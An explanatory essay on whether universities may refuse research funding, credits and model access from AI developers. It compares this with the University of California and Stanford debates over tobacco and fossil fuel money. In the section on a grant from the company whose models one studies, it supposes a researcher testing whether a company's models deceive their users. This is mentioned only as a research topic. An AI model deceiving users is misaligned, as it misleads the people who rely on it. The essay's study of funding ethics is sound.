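# University restrictions on research funding from AI developers: institutional bans and individual refusal

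## How AI developers' money and models reach university researchers

AI companies support a good deal of research that they do not carry out themselves. They sign contracts with universities for particular projects, donate money and computing time, hire professors as consultants, and let scientists use their models free or at a discount. Much of this support comes from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A researcher who objects to one of these companies can decline its support. It is harder to say whether a university can decline it on behalf of everyone who works there, and most of the relevant experience comes from funding by tobacco and fossil fuel companies.

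Asking whether a university can ban this funding could mean asking whether the ban is lawful, whether it fits the university's own rules, or whether there are good reasons for it. A ban is lawful if no statute, constitution or employment contract prevents it, but a university's rules sometimes give faculty more freedom than the law does. A private university might therefore have every legal right to forbid the money and still break its own faculty handbook by doing so. A public university might follow its procedures exactly and still reach a bad decision.

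It also matters who imposes the ban. A university's governing board, whose members are called regents or trustees at many US institutions, has final authority. Brest, Satz and colleagues (2024), in *DRAFT Report of the Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education*, recount how Princeton's trustees decided in 2021 to "dissociate" from certain fossil fuel companies by ending financial relations with them, including research funding. A president or provost might refuse a funder without involving the board. The members of a single department, school, institute or centre might also vote to take nothing from a company, while other units remain free to accept its money.

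All of these are institutional bans, meaning rules by which a university, or a part of it, refuses support from a named source for all its researchers. A department's vote to refuse support also counts, since it binds professors who voted against it. Individual abstention is a researcher's decision to decline support, which binds nobody else. Under conditional acceptance, researchers may take the support if they meet requirements such as prior review or disclosure. For example, many universities already apply conflict-of-interest rules to financial ties.

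Academic freedom includes the freedom of individual scholars to choose their subjects, reach their own conclusions and, on some accounts, choose their funders without interference from their university. It also includes a university's freedom to settle its own academic affairs without interference from governments, donors or companies. These two freedoms can conflict when a university bans a funder.

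A university's ability to refuse an AI developer's support depends on how that support reaches its researchers. The university can decline if it has to sign a contract, but it may not know there is a decision to make if it never sees one.

### The channels

The best description of the older routes comes from a Stanford committee on research funding from fossil fuel companies. Stanford's president set it up in December 2022, after students, faculty and others had urged the university's new sustainability school to refuse such funding. The committee, Brest and colleagues, sorted Stanford's outside research funding into sponsored research, gifts and industrial affiliate programmes.

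Sponsored research is done under a written contract with an outside funder. At Stanford, it supplies the vast majority of external research money, and the contract includes a statement of the work, a schedule, a line-item budget and a list of deliverables. The principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, proposes the topic and plan and spends the money within the agreed budget, but the contract is between the university and the sponsor. Stanford also charges 55 per cent for indirect costs, the overheads of running a research institution. Universities know more about this funding than about any other kind, because they cannot sign a contract without knowing who is paying and for what.

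In return for a gift, a university promises only to recognise the donor and to use the money as the donor wishes, and a gift agreement records those wishes. The donor gives the money to the university, even if one laboratory will spend it. Gifts have no deliverables and usually less oversight. The overhead is also lower, and Stanford takes 8 per cent. At those rates, $100,000 of laboratory spending costs a sponsor roughly $155,000 and a donor about $108,000, so a company and a professor who trust each other both benefit from calling the money a gift. But universities keep the right to turn gifts down, and Brest and colleagues list protecting the university's reputation as one of the accepted reasons. Gifts would be the easiest form of AI developer funding for a university to refuse.

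Companies that join a university's industrial affiliate programme pay a membership fee to support a group of researchers. The faculty in charge decide how to spend it on research or administration. Stanford had 77 of these programmes, which brought in $40.1 million in 2023. Nearly half were in the School of Engineering, and their fields included artificial intelligence and data science. Members get annual research reviews, newsletters and recruiting events. Under Stanford's rules, they get no early access to results or special rights to intellectual property, and ordinary members cannot veto or request projects. However, some programmes accepted extra payments, called "research tokens", for particular themes, and the committee wanted university officials to check whether these followed the rules.

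Formally the company joins a programme of the university, but in practice faculty start the programme, recruit its members and control the pooled money, and the central administration may know little about it. Brest and colleagues had difficulty gathering systematic information on which programmes took fossil fuel money, and had to ask the programmes one by one, with help from the sustainability school's dean. They concluded that the programmes had run without sufficient university oversight. An administration that wanted to ban an AI developer would first have to find out in the same way where the company was already a member.

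Computing credits differ from this pattern because they can reach a researcher without any payment to the university for its finance office to record. A credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's models or its cloud computers. Under Anthropic's AI for Science programme, researchers can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, and Anthropic describes any researcher as eligible. According to Kindora, a directory of funding programmes, applicants at a university must have the necessary consents from it. The university therefore formally has a say, but it relies on the applicant to ask. The researcher decides how to use the credits but can spend them only on the donor's products, whereas cash could in principle pay for a student, an instrument or a competitor's model.

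Discounted subscriptions are tied even more closely to individuals. Under Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), a principal investigator verified by the company opens the account, provides a payment method and adds lab members, up to 25 seats in total. (Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models.) Universities also control some access to Anthropic's products. According to Harvard's *Claude Science now available* (2026), Harvard researchers who want to use Claude Science, a desktop application for research, need a Harvard licence for Claude and sign in with their university credentials. Harvard made that agreement and could presumably end it for everyone. A lab head with a separate plan would keep access even if Harvard ended its agreement, unless another rule forbade it.

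Some universities are involved when individual researchers sign up. The University of Maryland's engineering school guides its principal investigators through the application in UMD's *Claude Team for Scientists*, and calls the offer almost certainly the cheapest way to give a whole research group access to Claude. The Australian National University went further and announced its credits as a partnership. ANU (2026) presented the university as one of four Australian research institutions in Anthropic's programme, with a team under Dan Andrews using Claude to analyse genetic sequencing data on rare diseases. The credits in such a case serve particular scientists, but the university knows about the arrangement and has publicly associated itself with it.

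Fellowships support an individual, most often a doctoral student or a recent graduate. A university that administers the stipend will normally be a party to the agreement, but a company that pays the fellow directly may deal with the fellow alone. Many fellowships are publicly announced, but others are harder to see because the money comes from a larger fund. At Stanford, affiliate fees pay for research fellowships, and programme directors told Brest and colleagues that these fellowships are a major source of support for foreign graduate students, who may have no other. A funding ban can therefore affect a student's ability to pay living costs.

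In personal consulting, the arrangement least like sponsored research, the researcher signs in a private capacity and keeps the fee, and the university learns of it only if its rules require disclosure. Honoraria, the one-off payments that speakers receive, work similarly. For its 2025 symposia on the economics of AI, Anthropic offered participants travel, accommodation and an honorarium, and held the events with Georgetown University and the London School of Economics. A university could thus be a partner in an event for which visiting academics were paid personally. A rule against research funding would not cover the honoraria. To restrict them, a university would have to claim the larger authority to regulate what its staff do in their own time.

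### What the developers offered in 2026

The largest single programme with a published sum is Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund. In June 2026, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* committed $200 million to the fund for large trials and evaluations of policies that might cushion the economic effects of AI. An Associated Press report that WTOP carried at the time found few details. Anthropic provided more in July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million. At the usual size, the fund would pay for about seven to forty projects.

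Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits may apply. Individual scholars may lead a project that their institution proposes, but Anthropic will not consider personal applications. This differs sharply from the company's earlier awards in the same field, which offered $10,000 to $50,000 plus $5,000 in credits and were aimed at academic economists and doctoral students, among others. Anthropic attributes the change partly to the difficulty of managing many small grants. Under the new rules, an economist whose university refuses to submit a proposal can seek the funding only by moving to another institution or finding one that will apply instead.

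Access to models has instead moved towards individual laboratories. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 seats for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times the usage, cost $15 a month. The regular monthly prices are $20 and $100, according to UMD. A laboratory that filled all 25 places with premium seats would save $25,500 over the year. At list prices, the whole offer is worth between $2.4 million and $10.2 million, depending on which seats people choose. That is much less than the $200 million fund, but the offer could reach hundreds of research groups, and in most of them one principal investigator would decide whether to accept it. After twelve months the plan renews at the current price unless the laboratory cancels.

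The credits programme is older and has grown by both methods. Anthropic started it in May 2025, at first with an emphasis on biology. By 28 October 2026 it had supported hundreds of projects in fields from medicine to mathematics, and Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) listed 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. If a partner foundation passes credits on to scientists it already supports, their university will have to decide whether the credits count as support from the foundation or from the developer.

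Google has made similar offers. In July 2026 Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens for researchers. Tokens are the units of text that companies use to meter the use of a model. OpenAI's largest recent commitment, $200 million, went to a US government programme.

These figures are not equivalent to cash. Giving away the use of its own model costs a company less than the list price, at least when it has spare computing capacity. The value to the researcher is also uncertain, because credits are worth their face value to a scientist who would have bought them anyway but less to one who would have spent the money on something else.

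### Support that arrives through governments and donors

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI. The Department of Energy runs it with a consortium of laboratories, companies and nonprofits. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) reported that consortium members had committed more than $800 million in support, ranging from computing credits and access to AI models to direct funding. It also said it was bringing in academic institutions.

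On 8 October, eleven companies made a much larger set of pledges, promising $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing for work across more than 15 federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The chipmakers Nvidia ($1 billion) and AMD ($500 million) accounted for most of it. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, so the frontier developers' share was about a fifth. Anthropic's portion runs over three years, according to its announcement in *Partnerships*. It is hard to tell how much of the $2.4 billion will reach university laboratories. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* noted that nobody had explained how companies would reserve capacity for scientists while paying customers compete for it.

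Amazon's cloud business will provide up to $50 million in credits over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners, for projects that fit federal priorities. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* reported that the October package also included a $100 million Genesis Mission Fellowship for doctoral programmes that combine AI with science or engineering. According to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, large teams that applied to one $293 million Genesis call had to include a private-sector partner, and companies outnumbered universities among the participants in the first 278 awards.

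These arrangements make a ban harder to draft. Suppose a university refuses research support from OpenAI, and one of its chemists then wins a federal award that includes OpenAI credits. The contract would be with a federal agency, but the credits would come from OpenAI. A strict rule would require the chemist to give up the credits, or perhaps the award, while a loose one would let the university receive OpenAI's support through the federal government. Researchers could still meet the partner requirement with another kind of company, but a ban would narrow their choice.

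Wealth from the AI industry also reaches universities through private donors. The Observer reports that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori has donated $108.3 million of computing time to universities and research institutes. It also lists a $200 million gift for AI research to the University of Southern California from Mark Stevens, a member of Nvidia's board, and his wife Mary. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity was among the donors who gave $100 million for a new computing college. None of these gifts came from a frontier AI developer, but they show how easily industry wealth can reach a campus under a person's name. A university that banned only company funding could not use that rule to refuse a similar gift from a developer's founder.

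### Why researchers want the support

Researchers accept AI developers' support partly because the models have become useful. Anthropic says scientists use Claude to generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. The company has an interest in saying so, but laboratories also apply for access, which suggests that they find the tool useful. Serious research on AI itself also needs computing power on a scale that few universities own. The Observer describes universities as racing for the resources to compete with private laboratories, which is why some of the gifts it lists are computing time or funding for supercomputers.

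Public money has also become less dependable. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that overall federal funding for research would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Lawmakers pressed him about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants from the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. They also raised a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money. At the same hearing Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science, drawn from the foundation, NASA and other agencies. Scientists who go where federal money is available may therefore end up using AI and dealing with the companies that supply it.

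Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) set the October pledges against continuing cuts to research on chronic disease and climate change, and accused the president of replacing established research institutions with friendly corporations. That may be a fair description of the politics, but it overstates how much the companies are contributing. The federal government distributes about $200 billion a year for research and development, according to IANS (2026). The entire $2.4 billion pledged would be a little over 1 per cent of that, even if the companies delivered it in a single year, and the part given as credits cannot pay a technician's salary or keep a clinical trial open.

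The proportions can be quite different for an individual laboratory. If a group has lost a grant and needs a lot of computing, a developer's credits may determine whether a project happens. Such a group loses far more by refusing developer support, or by obeying a ban, than a well-funded group does, and the gap widens each time a federal grant falls through.

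## The case for leaving the choice to each researcher

A laboratory that would lose a project without an AI developer's credits has an interest in deciding for itself whether to take them. During a dispute over tobacco money from 2004 to 2007, faculty at the University of California (UC) argued in detail that laboratories also have a right to make this kind of decision.

Some units of the University of California (UC) had voted to refuse all funding from tobacco companies. The Academic Senate, through which faculty share in running UC, had its research policy committee examine those votes. This led to the Senate's *Restrictions on Research Funding Sources* (2004), a general resolution that named no industry. Some professors objected to its content and to the lack of consultation, so the Senate's leaders sent it to every campus for review. The Assembly, the Senate's legislature, adopted an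 amended version on 11 May 2005. The Senate's chair sent it to UC's president with a covering letter, Blumenthal (2005), *Academic Senate Resolution on Research Funding Sources*.

### The argument in the 2005 resolution

The Senate began with freedom of inquiry, which UC's code of conduct requires professors to defend for one another. UC policy also requires the university to judge scholarship by professional standards alone. Colleagues who vote to refuse a grant because they think the funder is immoral or might misuse the results apply a different standard. Their vote can stop research in which nobody has found a professional fault. The Senate added that UC already had rules against the usual dangers, which required researchers to disclose conflicts of interest, guaranteed their freedom to publish and forbade misuse of the university's name. It concluded that faculty must be free "to accept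 or refuse research support from any source", as long as they follow their own conscience and university policy.

A University of California (UC) department or institute may not refuse to process, accept or administer an award because of who is paying, or make such money harder to apply for. Any professor may still decline it. Only the Regents, UC's governing board, may refuse a source on everyone's behalf. Faculty who want them to do so can take a proposal through their campus division to the statewide Senate, which can ask the president to put it to the board.

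The Senate added the part about the Regents in 2005, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest. Blumenthal called a ban by majority vote within a unit "a fundamental infringement" of the individual researcher's academic freedom. If so, a ban by the Regents would seem to infringe that freedom too. The Senate could reply that the Regents have the power to impose a ban but would be wrong to use it, which is roughly the view it took in 2006.

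### The votes of 2006 and 2007

In August 2006 a federal judge found that tobacco companies had broken racketeering law, and the chairman of the University of California Regents asked the Academic Senate whether the ruling justified a ban on their money. The Senate's Assembly debated the question on 11 October. According to the minutes, *Regular Meeting of the Assembly of the Academic Senate* (2007), members rejected two substitute motions after 85 minutes of argument. They then voted 27 to 16 to advise the president that a ban would raise "grave issues of academic freedom".

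At the same meeting, a large majority also declared that past tobacco funding had been shown to suppress academic freedom. Regents who favoured a ban asked what this meant. Oakley (2007), writing as the Senate's chair, forwarded an answer from a working group of five professors with differing views. The resolution's author had meant it to show that refusing tobacco money would be consistent with academic freedom, but some who voted for it thought they were only condemning the industry. Members could consistently condemn the industry's record and defend their colleagues' right to take its money, as the Senate's faculty welfare committee did.

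In January 2007 the University of California Regents considered RE-89, a proposal to refuse tobacco companies' money for research on tobacco, and asked the faculty for a clear answer. The Academic Senate reported in the agenda for its Assembly's vote that 15 of the 17 committees and campus divisions in its review opposed the ban. The Assembly rejected the ban by 43 to 4 on 9 May, according to The UCSD Guardian's *UC Senate Rejects Tobacco Money Ban* (2007).

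That margin exaggerates how far the faculty agreed. Two campuses reported ballots open to all their Senate members. At Riverside, 72 voted against the ban and 52 for it. At San Francisco, which specialises in medicine and health, 59 per cent wanted the Senate to endorse it and 38 per cent did not. The UCSF Academic Senate's *Ballot on Tobacco Industry Funding Research* (2007) also reports a poll of a wider group, including clinical and adjunct faculty, on whether they should refuse all tobacco money under an agreement binding everyone at UCSF. About a third of those polled replied, and 64 per cent of the 641 respondents said yes. That majority supported an agreement of a kind the 2005 resolution forbids, because it would bind people on the campus who disagreed with it.

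Votes by representatives were more lopsided. The Davis assembly opposed the ban by 47 to 1, and the lone supporter was Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist, according to UC Davis' *Senate rejects effort to rid UC of tobacco cash*. Faye Crosby, who chaired the Santa Cruz division, personally favoured the ban but felt obliged to represent her division's opposition. She conceded that the Regents had not explained what made tobacco unique. The votes are good evidence that UC's faculty institutions held the principle firmly, but weaker evidence of what individual professors thought.

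### Stanford's rule and its 2007 vote

Stanford University has had a similar rule for longer. Under its *Principles Concerning Research*, scholars should be free to choose their subjects, "to seek support from any source" and to reach their own conclusions. The US Office of Research Integrity dates the policy to 8 December 1971.

In April 2007 the research committee of Stanford's Faculty Senate proposed a ban on tobacco company funding, as an exception to the principle that researchers choose their own funders. The committee's chair, the electrical engineer Bernd Girod, argued that the principle already had limits, such as the rules on conflicts of interest and openness, and that another could be justified in rare circumstances. Existing grants could continue and even be renewed, and the university would reconsider the ban after ten years. The Faculty Senate still voted it down in May, by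 21 to 10.

Little money was at stake in Stanford's debate over banning tobacco funding. According to Stanford Magazine's *Ties That Bind* (2008), one researcher held one tobacco grant, worth $365,000, at a university with more than $1 billion in sponsored research. Opponents of the ban wanted to leave such decisions to individual researchers. Ann Arvin, the dean of research, said the ban would replace trust in individual conscience with "a collective judgment". John Etchemendy, the provost, said faculty often wrote to him asking the university to stop colleagues from doing certain research, taking certain money or publishing certain views. If such requests are common, a university that agrees to one will have trouble explaining why it refuses the next.

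A few weeks later the same body unanimously amended the research principles to emphasise that researchers are personally responsible for ensuring that their funding is consistent with their own judgement and conscience and with professional ethics. Debra Satz, a Stanford philosopher, argued that this made the decision more than a matter of personal taste, because a professional role carries duties. On this view, leaving the choice to researchers still allows colleagues to criticise it, but not to make it for them.

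### The 2024 committee's two arguments

Satz later co-chaired the Stanford committee on fossil fuel funding. One of Brest and colleagues' two arguments against a general ban was the freedom to seek support from any source, which they thought gives sponsored research nearly absolute protection. They cited the 2007 vote as confirmation and left sponsored research out of their inquiry.

Their second argument came from Stanford's 1974 Statement on Academic Freedom, which promises scholars freedom from "institutional orthodoxy". The committee compared this to the University of Chicago's principle of institutional neutrality, under which the university takes no side on political or moral questions outside its own affairs. Campaigners had asked Stanford to stop taking funding from oil companies that lacked a credible plan for cutting emissions. Administrators would first have to decide what makes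 a plan credible, including whether a company may buy offsets or meet its target by selling its dirtiest assets. Stanford's own researchers were publishing competing answers to such questions. An official answer could discourage researchers who disagreed, and the committee thought administrators had no authority to give one.

Freedom of research protects the professor who wants the grant, whatever the university's reason for refusing it. The bar on orthodoxy protects everyone on campus, including those who would never apply, but only against bans that rest on a contested moral or political judgement. A university that refused a funder for another reason, such as a threat to security, would still have to answer the argument from freedom of research, but perhaps not the one about orthodoxy.

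The committee allowed more room for refusal in industrial affiliate programmes. A dean and the vice provost for research must approve each programme every year, so officials already have discretion over whether researchers can receive company money this way. Stanford had used that discretion in 2021, when it stopped accepting affiliate fees from the Chinese company Huawei because of possible threats to national security.

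Brest and colleagues accepted two further grounds for excluding an affiliate. Stanford could exclude a company if there was credible evidence that the association was seriously harming the university's reputation, much as it can refuse a gift. It might also exclude a company that had consistently and deliberately falsified scientific results, because doing so undermines the university's search for truth, whatever the company's business. The committee wanted clear and objective criteria before anyone applied the second ground. It knew that Princeton's trustees had considered cutting ties over climate disinformation and had found the bar "exceedingly high". Stanford's president endorsed the findings, and Stanford News reported that a law school class would work on possible criteria that autumn.

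The exception for reputation fits poorly with the argument about orthodoxy. It lets Stanford drop a company because enough other people think the company is behaving badly, but not because Stanford's president thinks so. The committee reasoned that predicting what students, staff and the public will think does not impose the university's own standards on anyone. However, a determined campaign against a company could then create the harm that justifies excluding it, and professors with unpopular funders would have the least protection. The committee had also heard that refusing the money might damage Stanford's reputation.

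### Whether needing money creates a claim to it

Much of the case depends on extending researchers' freedom to choose what they study to the funding they need to study it. John Hennessy, Stanford's president in 2007, made this argument directly when he said that for scientists, a restriction on funding is in effect a restriction on research.

This follows only if nobody else will fund the research. John Moores, the regent who proposed UC's ban, asked the Senate for examples of good research that had been blocked at universities that banned tobacco funding. The working group whose answers Oakley forwarded knew of none, though it warned that such cases would be hard to find without a survey. Moores argued that worthy science generally finds a funder. At Stanford, the tobacco grant made up 14 per cent of the recipient's research budget, and he chose not to renew it after the controversy.

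AI developers' funding may be harder to replace than tobacco companies' funding was. In late 2006, UC's active tobacco grants totaled about $15.8 million. A single grant from Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund could be nearly twice that, for a trial so large that few other funders would pay for it. Hennessy's point is much stronger for a researcher who wants to run such a trial than it was for most recipients of tobacco money.

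Freedom to do research does not normally include a right to the means, even when nobody else will pay for them. An astronomer remains free even if her university declines to build a telescope. A researcher with a willing funder asks only that the university not stand in the way, but the university must still sign an agreement, administer the money and accept some association with the funder. At UC, awards go to the corporation called the Regents of the University of California, which takes on the contract's commitments. Stanford's policy, read literally, promises only the freedom to "seek" support. UC's resolution goes further by forbidding units to refuse the paperwork.

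A defender of individual choice can reply that researchers often can't get this money on their own, since sponsored research contracts and Anthropic's fund both require an institution. An institution with that much control should not block funding because it dislikes the funder. This is a good reply, but it supports only a presumption in the researcher's favor, not a right to take money from any willing funder. Under that presumption, the university would process a lawful award unless it had a reason connected with the research itself, such as a clause that would let the sponsor block publication. Disapproval of the funder would not normally be enough. The presumption should be strongest where no substitute exists, and weaker where the researcher could do the same work with another funder's money.

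### Tobacco first, then everyone else

Opponents of the tobacco bans also asked which industry would be next. UC's academic freedom committee pointed out that winemakers supported research at Davis, and that a chocolate company had funded at least 20 UC researchers while obesity was rising. Other faculty named oil, timber, drugs and defence. Frederick Ruiz, a regent who agreed with them, added nuclear energy and abortion, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Regents Drop Ban on Tobacco Research* (2007). Hennessy pointed to the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, and argued that a university that refused its money on moral grounds would have to close half its physics department.

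But universities often rule out particular kinds of funding or investment. Stanford's faculty banned classified research in 1969, a decision that Etchemendy himself described as refusing "a whole kind of funding". Stanford also sold its holdings in coal companies in 2014. Supporters of the tobacco ban at UC Irvine recalled that the university had divested from South Africa over apartheid. None of these decisions forced the university to refuse every other controversial source. Rush Rehm, a drama professor at Stanford, thought the slippery slope led instead towards excessive corporate influence over universities.

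Defenders of individual choice can accept some of these examples. Secret research is unacceptable because universities exist to spread knowledge, and a rule against it applies equally to the Army and to a charity. Stanford has also turned down foundation money because of its terms. After 11 September 2001, several respectable foundations, including Ford and Rockefeller, adopted terms that would have made the university answer for its members' political activities. Stanford declined, and the provost's office replaced the lost funds, including one grant of $500,000. In all these cases the university objected to the terms and would have accepted the same funder's money on better terms. The divestments and the Huawei decision are harder to explain this way, because they singled out companies.

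Stanford's later history casts doubt on one version of the warning, that a first ban invites demands for others. Its faculty refused to set a precedent with tobacco in 2007, yet students and faculty demanded a ban on fossil fuel money fifteen years later. The earlier refusal did make that demand easier to reject, because Brest and colleagues could point to a consistent policy. A precedent probably affects how a university can answer requests for bans more than whether people make them. UC's working group similarly advised that even one ban would need a general principle behind it, so that the university could distinguish the next case.

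A university that accepts bans also gives outside funders a reason to demand them. UC San Diego already held a grant from the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking organisation, when officials noticed that its terms barred other faculty from taking tobacco money. When the grant came up for renewal in 2002, the university asked the foundation to drop the condition. The foundation refused, and UC gave up the money. A philanthropist who opposed a particular AI developer could attach a similar condition to a gift, and so could a developer that wanted to stop a competitor from funding research at the university. A university with a firm rule that researchers choose their own funders can refuse both.

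Enforcement was another worry. In 2007, as the tobacco company Altria was separating from Kraft Foods, UC's academic freedom committee asked who would decide whether a grant from Kraft counted as tobacco money. Support from AI developers raises this problem more often, because their credits also reach laboratories through foundations and federal awards. This is a reason to draft a ban carefully or limit it to direct support, but it has little to do with academic freedom.

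### A grant from the company whose models one studies

Suppose a computer scientist publishes tests of whether one company's models deceive their users, and the company offers to sponsor three more years of the work. Under UC's resolution, her department could not block the grant on the grounds that it came from an AI developer. She could decline it, and only the Regents could refuse it for her. At Stanford she would have the same near-absolute protection for a sponsored project. If the company instead paid through an affiliate programme, a dean would have some discretion, and if it offered a gift to her laboratory, the university could turn it down to protect its reputation. Her academic freedom alone can't easily explain that difference, because the company, the scientist and the experiments could be identical in each case.

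The argument about orthodoxy is a good answer to colleagues who object that the company is recklessly building dangerous technology. Scholars disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and whether particular developers are making it safer, and some study these questions. A university that banned the company for recklessness would be taking an official position in that debate, much as Stanford would have done by grading oil companies' climate plans. If the company were proven to have repeatedly falsified its safety results, the case could fall under the exception that Brest and colleagues left open.

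Another objection is that nobody should take money from a company while evaluating its products. This objection doesn't depend on a moral judgement about AI developers, so neither UC's resolution nor the argument about orthodoxy is an answer to it. It would apply equally to a pharmacologist testing a sponsor's drug, but not to a historian who takes the same company's money for unrelated work. UC's resolution protects only awards that comply with university policy, and a general conflict-of-interest rule is such a policy. A university could therefore restrict a grant for evaluating the funder's products and still let researchers choose their funders in other cases.

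Supporters of individual choice would prefer safeguards in the contract to a ban. UC's academic freedom committee proposed agreements that keep a company's staff out of the design of experiments, the analysis, the writing and the decision to publish. An AI developer could sign such an agreement and still have influence that a tobacco company lacked. Tobacco researchers could buy cigarettes in a shop, but the developer controls the model and can alter it or withdraw access during the study. The researcher may also want another grant, and freedom to publish does less to ensure that she runs the tests most likely to embarrass her sponsor than to protect the results she already has. Brest and colleagues answered a similar worry, that oil money steers research towards some topics, by arguing that faculty judgement is the proper check and that a ban for this reason would itself violate researchers'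 right to choose their subjects.

A ban could also take money away from researchers looking for faults in the company's models, and it would not stop the company from exploiting favourable findings. Etchemendy observed in 2007 that tobacco companies could twist research whoever had paid for it, and that their account would be more believable if they had not funded it. An AI developer could likewise advertise a good result from a scientist who had refused its money.

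The freedom to choose also belongs to fewer people than the phrase "each researcher" suggests. UC's resolution protects individual faculty members, and the principal investigator decides whether to apply. A doctoral student in the same laboratory who objects to the company can avoid its money only by finding another source of pay or another supervisor.

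## The case for letting the institution refuse

Like doctoral students, colleagues and university officials are affected by a choice of sponsor they did not make. Colleagues share the researcher's affiliation, and an official has to sign the contract. Supporters of institutional bans argue that one professor should not make such a decision alone.

The simplest argument for letting a university refuse is that it is a party to the contract, and anyone who must sign an agreement can usually decline to. A background paper on UC's proposed ban on tobacco funding, which Bertero-Barceló (2007) sent to faculty committees in *Systemwide Review of The Regents’ Proposed RE-89*, records the usual reply that taking a company's money does not endorse its products or conduct. That is a fair account of what a university means by its signature, but the sponsor may still gain from the association. Bob Stout,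 who led BP's regulatory policy, wrote in 2019 that its ties to top universities were "key parts of our long-term relationship building", according to The New Republic's *These Elite Universities Have a Fossil Fuel Problem*. Similarly, the American Association of University Professors published an article arguing that professors with Koch funding lent their universities' credibility to Koch Industries' lobbying. A company can truthfully say that it funds research at a famous university, even if the contract disclaims any endorsement.

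When a professor's industry funding embarrasses a university, colleagues who took none of the money share the embarrassment. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, was leading a project on companies' climate pledges while earning about $350,000 a year on the board of the oil company ConocoPhillips. When students and faculty learned of this, they objected and called on Freeman to leave the board, The New Republic reported. A ban on research funding would not have covered the board salary, but the reaction shows that people on a campus can regard one professor's ties as their concern.

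A ban can also damage reputations. UC's vice chancellors for research warned that banning tobacco money might unfairly cast doubt on the faculty's integrity, and a committee at Riverside thought the implied lack of confidence would harm the university. Embarrassment is therefore a weak reason for a ban unless there is also evidence that the sponsor has misused research, which supporters of the UC ban thought they had.

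### What RE-89 would have forbidden

The regent John Moores put RE-89 to the board's finance committee on 18 January 2007. The proposal conceded that the university should restrict research freedom only in "rare and compelling circumstance", but stated that the tobacco companies had met this test by using sponsored research, as an industry, to support a public deception about their products.

The Regents would not accept money to study tobacco use, its effects on individuals and society, or tobacco-related diseases if the money came from tobacco manufacturers or distributors, their affiliates, or any company that controlled them or that they controlled. Existing awards could continue, as could awards resulting from proposals submitted before the policy took effect.

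RE-89 would have barred professors only from using tobacco companies' money to study tobacco. A professor could still have studied nicotine addiction with a federal grant, or taken Philip Morris's money for work unrelated to tobacco. This was narrower than a ban on the topic, which would have stopped professors from studying smoking with anyone's money, and narrower than the earlier votes by University of California (UC) units to refuse all tobacco money. In the agenda for its members' vote, the UC Academic Senate described RE-89 more broadly, as a ban on "research funding from the tobacco industry".

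The narrow wording weakens the objection that restricting funding restricts research. Governments and health charities also pay for studies of smoking, so few researchers would have had to abandon the subject.

However, it addresses only one of the supporters' worries. It would have stopped companies from paying for answers in which they had a stake, but they could still have bought respectability. Philip Morris could have gone on sponsoring good science on other subjects and advertising the connection. Gifts for other purposes could also have continued. UC campuses had reported about 11 gifts from tobacco-related companies since the 2005 fiscal year, worth about $485,000.

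Since 1995, UC researchers had received about 108 tobacco-related awards worth $37 million in total, a small amount for a university that brought in more than $4 billion in contracts and grants in the 2006 fiscal year alone. Supporters of the ban said they objected on principle, regardless of the amount.

### The supporters' evidence

Stanton Glantz, a professor at UC San Francisco and a longstanding critic of the tobacco industry, argued for a ban as a member of the Senate's Assembly. Before its October 2006 debate, he sent the other members a memorandum, enclosing a letter about tobacco funding from California's attorney general to the Regents, an essay on academic freedom by a former UC president, and UC's policies on academic freedom and faculty conduct. In January he made a presentation to the Regents, and in February he gave the Assembly a chronological list of other universities' tobacco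 policies. The UC Davis Academic Senate posted his slides and a timeline for its members. His enclosures suggest that he wanted to show that a ban was both compatible with UC's principles and justified by the industry's conduct.

Glantz had also investigated the industry's research himself. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, defended their criticism of the 16 Cities Study, which compared people's exposure to secondhand smoke at work and at home. They had traced the study to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which they said controlled the research throughout and wanted to block a federal rule on smoking at work. The published analysis pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. When Barnes and colleagues separated the two kinds of workplace, the same data indicated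 that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and almost eliminate it for most others.

The data in the 16 Cities Study were good enough for its critics to use. Its comparison was misleading and gave the tobacco industry a result it could cite against smoking restrictions. But a rule that kept sponsors out of the design and analysis might have prevented this, so the study supports strict contracts at least as well as it supports a ban.

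The case for a ban is stronger if a sponsor can mislead people without interfering in the research. RE-89's supporters said the tobacco companies did this by funding some good basic science alongside inferior work, then using the good science to make the whole programme credible. A professor could follow every rule on research integrity and still help a sponsor do this. Supporters at UC Irvine objected that the money gave the companies "a cloak of respectability", and stressed that they were not accusing such colleagues of misconduct.

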